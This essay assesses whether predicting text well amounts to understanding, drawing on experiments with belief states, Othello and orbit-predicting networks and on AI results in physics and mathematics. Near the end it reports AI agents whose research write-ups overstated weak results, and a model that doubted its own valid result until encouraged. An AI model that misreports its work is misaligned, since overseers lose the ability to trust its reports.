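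1. What people write depends on the world, including their own thoughts and feelings. Text is therefore "a projection of the world".
2. Training a network to predict text amounts to compressing the text.
3. Compressing text really well requires representing whatever produced it.
4. So a network that predicts text well enough represents the people and events behind it.
5. To represent them in this way is to understand them.
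6. So a network that predicts text well enough understands the reality behind the text.

Step 1 is true of a weather log but not of everything people write, as the essays about "retropositional" novels show. Step 2 is a mathematical fact. If a model's total log loss on a book is a million bits, anyone who has the model can store the book in about a million bits and recover it exactly.

Step 5 depends on what kind of understanding is meant. In a talk published by Stanford eCorner (2023), Sutskever described prediction as the way to "operationalize" understanding, or make it measurable. That is reasonable if prediction is a sign of understanding. Defining understanding as accurate prediction would establish the conclusion without the other steps, but it would also imply that a tide table understands the sea because it predicts the tides accurately.

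The argument depends mostly on step 3, which Sutskever illustrates with a detective novel. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and begins to name the criminal, and the network has to predict the next word. Sutskever suggests that a network that reliably gets the name right must have followed the plot and the clues.

Sutskever's detective novel example is a good one, but it also shows why a low average loss proves little about understanding. Suppose there are eight suspects. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 3 bits on the culprit's name, and solving the crime could reduce that to zero. In a novel of 130,000 tokens, this lowers the average loss by about 0.00002 bits per token. Learning how the author uses commas would lower it far more. The model might also get the name without following the clues, because it has seen a review of the book or because the obvious suspect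 is rarely guilty. Sutskever could reply that the claim is only about predicting well *enough*, and that a perfect predictor would need to solve the crime in any new novel. This is plausible, but no actual network predicts perfectly.

### A hidden variable behind the reports

Step 3 is easier to assess in a case simple enough to calculate. Suppose each day is either rainy or dry, and the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9. The forecaster never sees the weather, only a daily report that says "wet" or "dry" and matches the weather with probability 0.8. If the forecaster starts at even odds and reads "wet", the probability of rain becomes

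(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80.

The weather may change overnight, so the probability of rain the next day is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The next report is therefore "wet" with probability

0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644.

If it does say "wet", the probability of rain rises to 0.592 / 0.644, or about 0.92.

A forecaster who used only the latest report would give "wet" a probability of 0.644 after every wet report. This is decent, but a forecaster who kept track of the probability of rain would do better. The right probability of another wet report is 0.72 after a long run of wet reports, but only 0.44 after a single wet report that follows a long run of dry ones. The probability of rain sums up everything in the past reports that matters for predicting future ones.

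The probability of rain is this forecaster's belief state, in the technical sense. Predicting well requires tracking this probability or something equivalent, so step 3 is at least partly right.

However, the forecaster can't tell from the reports alone that the hidden variable is the weather. A reporter who never looks outside would produce the same statistics if his mood stayed the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9 and he wrote "wet" on 80% of his gloomy days and 20% of his cheerful ones. The ideal forecaster would make the same calculations in both cases. It would need other evidence, such as diaries that mention umbrellas, to tell rain from gloom. So a forecaster may have to model how a hidden variable behaves to predict text well, but it doesn't have to identify what the variable is.

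### Belief states inside networks

Networks might still predict well in some cruder way. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested this with small transformers, the kind of network most current language models use. They trained one on the output of a process that has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. The network received only the letters.

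The ideal predictor's belief state for this process consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one hidden state, and each new letter moves the point. The points that the predictor can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. This pattern is so intricate that a network would not be expected to contain it by accident.

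At each position in the text, the network's final layer produces 64 numbers. The researchers used linear regression to find weighted sums of these numbers that best approximated the three ideal probabilities. When they plotted the results, the fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training and also appeared for inputs left out of the regression. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the points clustered in the middle of the triangle, so the regression alone did not produce the fractal.

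A more surprising result came from a network trained to predict the next token in a process that repeats a cycle of three digits. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first digit doesn't help predict the second, so a network that kept only the information it needed for the next token could discard it, but would then be unable to predict the third. The trained network kept such information. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between ideal belief states, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. They matched distances between next-token predictions much less well, with an R² of 0.31.

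Shai and colleagues worked with only three to five hidden states and two or three kinds of token. They also didn't test whether the network updates its belief states by anything like Bayes' rule. Two papers from 2026 take the idea closer to ordinary language models.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing models with up to 9 billion weights, without training them further. The researchers filled the context window with sequences of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q …", drawn from 40 hidden processes. Thirty of the processes were new, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, probes could read the belief state from the activations at the best layer with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

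The team also changed the activations for the last ten letters to match a different belief state. The models' predictions shifted towards what that belief state implied, but inserting a random belief state did not have this effect. This suggests that the models use the information that the probes find. But a belief state also contains the probabilities for the next letter, and Balcells and colleagues accept that changing these could account for the shift. Although they chose processes that the models could learn to predict well, the models' predictions were typically only about as accurate as those of a predictor that remembers the last three to five letters. The models' activations seem to contain more information about the hidden process than the models use in their predictions.

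In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used text more like English than strings of Fs and Qs. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while its activations were pushed in one of eight directions. The direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. Jerpelea then trained a new network with 110 million weights on the documents alone. A probe of this network partly recovered what an ideal observer, who knew exactly how the pushing worked, would believe about the current direction (R² = 0.49). The probe's best guess at the direction was right 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer.

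Jerpelea's control network did nearly as well. It was trained on documents in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven at random, so it could not learn about the ring, but it still scored 0.41 on the original documents. Most of the tracking therefore came from recognising how each direction affected the text, and only a little from having learned which direction was likely to follow. The original network did learn something about the ring, because its average activations for the eight directions fitted a circle in the correct order better than in any of the other 2,519 possible orders. But the effect was faint, and real text has many hidden variables that a network must represent in limited space.

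### How much of the Othello board a network learns

Shai and colleagues point out that the belief state of a network that predicts Othello moves should be the board, because the position determines which moves can follow. Probes of Othello-GPT found a record of the board, and changing that record changed the predicted moves. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a simple probe works better if it labels pieces as "mine" or "my opponent's" instead of black or white, which makes sense because the rules are the same for both players.

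Other researchers concluded in 2024 that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules that each work in some positions, rather than one general method for updating the board. Vafa and colleagues reached a similar view. They trained several kinds of network on 20 million games, and the networks' top-ranked moves were legal more than 99% of the time. They then trained a network further to output the whole board. Its boards often contained mistakes, but the incorrect boards frequently had the same legal moves as the correct ones, so the network had recovered enough of the board to play by the rules.

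An ideal predictor would have to distinguish between two boards that allow the same moves now, because they may allow different moves later. A nearly ideal network can usually predict well without doing so. These results don't strictly contradict the earlier probe results. A probe shows that information about the board is present somewhere in the activations, whereas Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network relies on that information when it learns a new task.

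### The inductive bias probe

Any learner that generalises from a few examples has to favour some patterns over others, a tendency called its inductive bias. For example, someone who thinks about Othello in terms of the board should treat two games alike when they have reached the same position, even if the players made the moves in a different order.

Vafa and colleagues measure this with what they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike the truth probes of earlier research, it trains the network itself on new tasks and looks at its answers. One of their examples is a counter on a line of five squares. It starts on square 1 and can move right, move left or stay put, so "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both leave it on square 2. The researchers first train a network to predict the moves. They then give each square a random label, 0 or 1, train the network further on 100 labelled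 sequences, and collect its predictions for new ones. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels and calculate two measures:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same square),

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different squares).

Both measures are necessary because a network that always answers 1 would do perfectly at respecting state and fail completely at distinguishing it. A perfect score is 1, and an uninformative network would score 0. A transformer trained on the five-square line scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older kind of network, scored higher on both, with 0.78 and 0.92.

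On Othello, the trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the two measures. The same design without any training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves improved neither score. However, training on games did help with new tasks that depend on the board. When the task was to say which colour had more pieces, the trained network was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. The trained network had evidently learned something useful about the board, even though its guesses from 100 examples were not very consistent with the board's state.

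### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

For the paper's best-known result, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system was given as a list of the planets' positions at regular intervals, such as every week. The transformer then predicted orbits in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

In Newton's account, the next position follows from the masses, relative positions and velocities of the bodies. The force between a planet and its sun is

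F = G*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network further to output this force, and gave it the true values at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system. Its answers for the other points were poor.

They also trained it on forces from thousands of other systems, then had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers used a simple method that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

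The orbit network is a counterexample to any simple version of step 3. It predicted orbits almost perfectly but, like Kepler, couldn't get from orbits to forces. It hadn't learned the law that generated the data in a form it could apply to this closely related task. More training on orbits probably wouldn't have helped much, because there was almost no error left to correct.

The experiment shows that a network can predict orbits well without arriving at Newton's account of them. The network could still have had a model of the hidden causes. Kepler's ellipses also correctly describe something real, and a network could use them to predict orbits without calculating any forces.

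### How three changes brought the forces back

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to choices in how Vafa and colleagues had set up the network. The original network received positions as tokens, with 7,000 for each coordinate. Before training, the tokens for neighbouring positions are no more alike than the tokens for distant ones. The network had to learn which positions are close together, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could hardly have worked out a force that depends on distance.

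Liu and colleagues therefore gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This let small errors build up from one prediction to the next until the planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. They fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the networks to recover from slightly wrong inputs.

The network now predicted orbits well, but it still preferred Kepler to Newton. To change that, the researchers cut its context window from 100 positions to two. Two positions are enough for Newton's laws, because over a short time interval Δ*t*

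next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)².

The acceleration comes from the force, so a network that sees only two positions has a good reason to calculate it. A network that sees 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. The researchers used linear probes to look for both kinds of quantity, with these results:

| What the probe looked for | R² with 2 positions | R² with 100 positions |
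|---|---|---|
| Forces | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size and shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues have shown that an ordinary transformer can learn something very close to Newton's forces from orbits alone. It did so when given a shorter window of past points, but this also made its predictions less accurate over long stretches. Networks with longer windows fitted an ellipse to many points, which is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two. Sutskever told Huang that the better a network predicts the next word, the more it understands. But if understanding orbits means grasping the forces behind them, the more accurate networks here understood less.

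There are two reasons to be cautious about the reply. First, every orbit in Liu and colleagues' data has a sun of the same mass, so the pull on a planet depends only on its position. The networks in the earlier experiment also had to work out how the masses differed between systems. Second, Liu and colleagues didn't test whether their networks would use the forces on a new task, the kind of test that Vafa's network failed. They suggest that a Newtonian network would cope better with situations unlike anything in its training, but present this as speculation.

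They also knew which answer they wanted, and chose a window of two positions because Newton's laws need only two. A scientist looking for an unknown law wouldn't have this knowledge, though a general preference for simple, local explanations might partly make up for it.

### From small networks to large language models

These experiments are most useful for showing what is possible. The belief-state results show that training on prediction can produce a detailed internal record of hidden causes. The orbit results show that a network can also make near-perfect predictions without learning the law that governs the orbits. Neither result shows how often each outcome occurs when a much larger network learns from ordinary text.

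Balcells and colleagues found some direct support in large models for the results on belief states, but their sequences came from small processes they had designed. Nobody can calculate the ideal belief state for natural language. Shai and colleagues expect it to have more dimensions than a network has room for, so a language model would have to compress it and lose some distinctions. Presumably, the distinctions that lower the loss most are the most likely to survive, which puts a detail that matters only once in a long novel at a disadvantage.

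It is harder to generalize from the orbit network's failure to language models, because they were trained on physics textbooks. The orbit network never encountered the idea of force until the researchers asked for one, while a language model has seen Newton's law written out thousands of times, along with explanations, worked problems and students' objections. The model doesn't need to discover the law in a list of positions, so the more relevant question is whether it can apply the law when nobody mentions it.

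Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of this test in 2025 on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet, along with the strength of the force on it at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. The prompt said that a planet was orbiting the sun but not that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. All three models could have stated Newton's law if asked, so they seem to have failed to apply a principle they had already learned. But the test covered only five solar systems, and the models are now well over a year old.

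### Solving problems that nobody had published

Some critics say a language model that appears to understand physics or mathematics is only recombining text it has seen. If "recombining" includes any use of known ideas in a new order, most mathematicians do it too, so it isn't much of an objection. The objection is more serious if it means the model strings together plausible steps without keeping track of whether they are right. A model that worked this way should fail on long problems whose answers appear nowhere in its training text.

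Chandra and colleagues' *TheoPhysEval* (2026) contains 50 problems of this sort, all unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of them, for less than $3 each on average. This would be extremely hard to do by imitating the look of a physics paper. Several of its answers seemed wrong at first, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions. In those cases, a system that only predicted what the expert would write should have reproduced the expert's error.

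The problems were well defined, so someone else had already decided what was worth calculating and what would count as an answer. A high score is therefore strong evidence that the model can apply principles to new tasks, but it doesn't measure whether the model could have chosen the problems or could explain the results to a student.

Mathematics provides even clearer examples, because a proof is correct or not regardless of what anyone expected. 3-SAT asks whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the number of steps must grow exponentially with *n* for any method, and many published results relied on it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the hypothesis with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than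 *n*. If the exponent were *n*/log₂ *n*, for example, a problem with 1,024 variables would take about 2¹⁰² steps instead of 2¹⁰²⁴.

An internal version of Claude found the core algorithm without human input. It may well have built the algorithm from known techniques, as people usually do. But it can't have copied the conclusion, because the literature it learned from mostly assumed the opposite. If it had just continued the text as an expert most likely would have, it would have said that no such algorithm exists.

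Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar conflict between what a model could do and what its training text suggested. In August 2026, a staff member asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, which remained open until it was proved with AI that November, but it did improve a long-standing bound on how many of the function's zeros are where the hypothesis places them. At first it responded sceptically to its own result, and it continued only after some encouragement. Anthropic suggests this may be because it had learned in training that open problems are hard and AI models are limited. If so, it underestimated its own ability based on what people had written about earlier models.

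In a note that Willison (2026) quotes, the computer scientist Donald Knuth reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Knuth had been sceptical of generative AI, and wrote that he would have to revise his opinions. His own work on the problem was a better guide to its difficulty than the fluency of the solution.

These successes are weaker evidence for Sutskever's argument than they may appear. The models had been post-trained, so the results can't show that predicting text alone would have been enough.

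Models have done less well where success is harder to check. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that they generalise dramatically worse than people. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. They could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models, which already knew about the method, did better but still didn't fully match it.

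This result shows that a model can have an enormous amount of relevant knowledge and be able to test its ideas, yet still not find a principle that someone else found. That principle plays the role that Newton's laws play in the orbit experiments. The result doesn't establish that the models merely recombine text, because most human researchers would also fail to match a particular colleague's best idea, and the models did achieve 15% of the improvement.

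The models' write-ups also overstated what they had achieved. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with answers that are easy to verify, and describes two tests that didn't. In each, agents received the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and thousands of dollars of computing time. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A system that had learned how successful papers read, but not how to tell when a result is weak, might produce work like this, as might an inexperienced researcher with a deadline.
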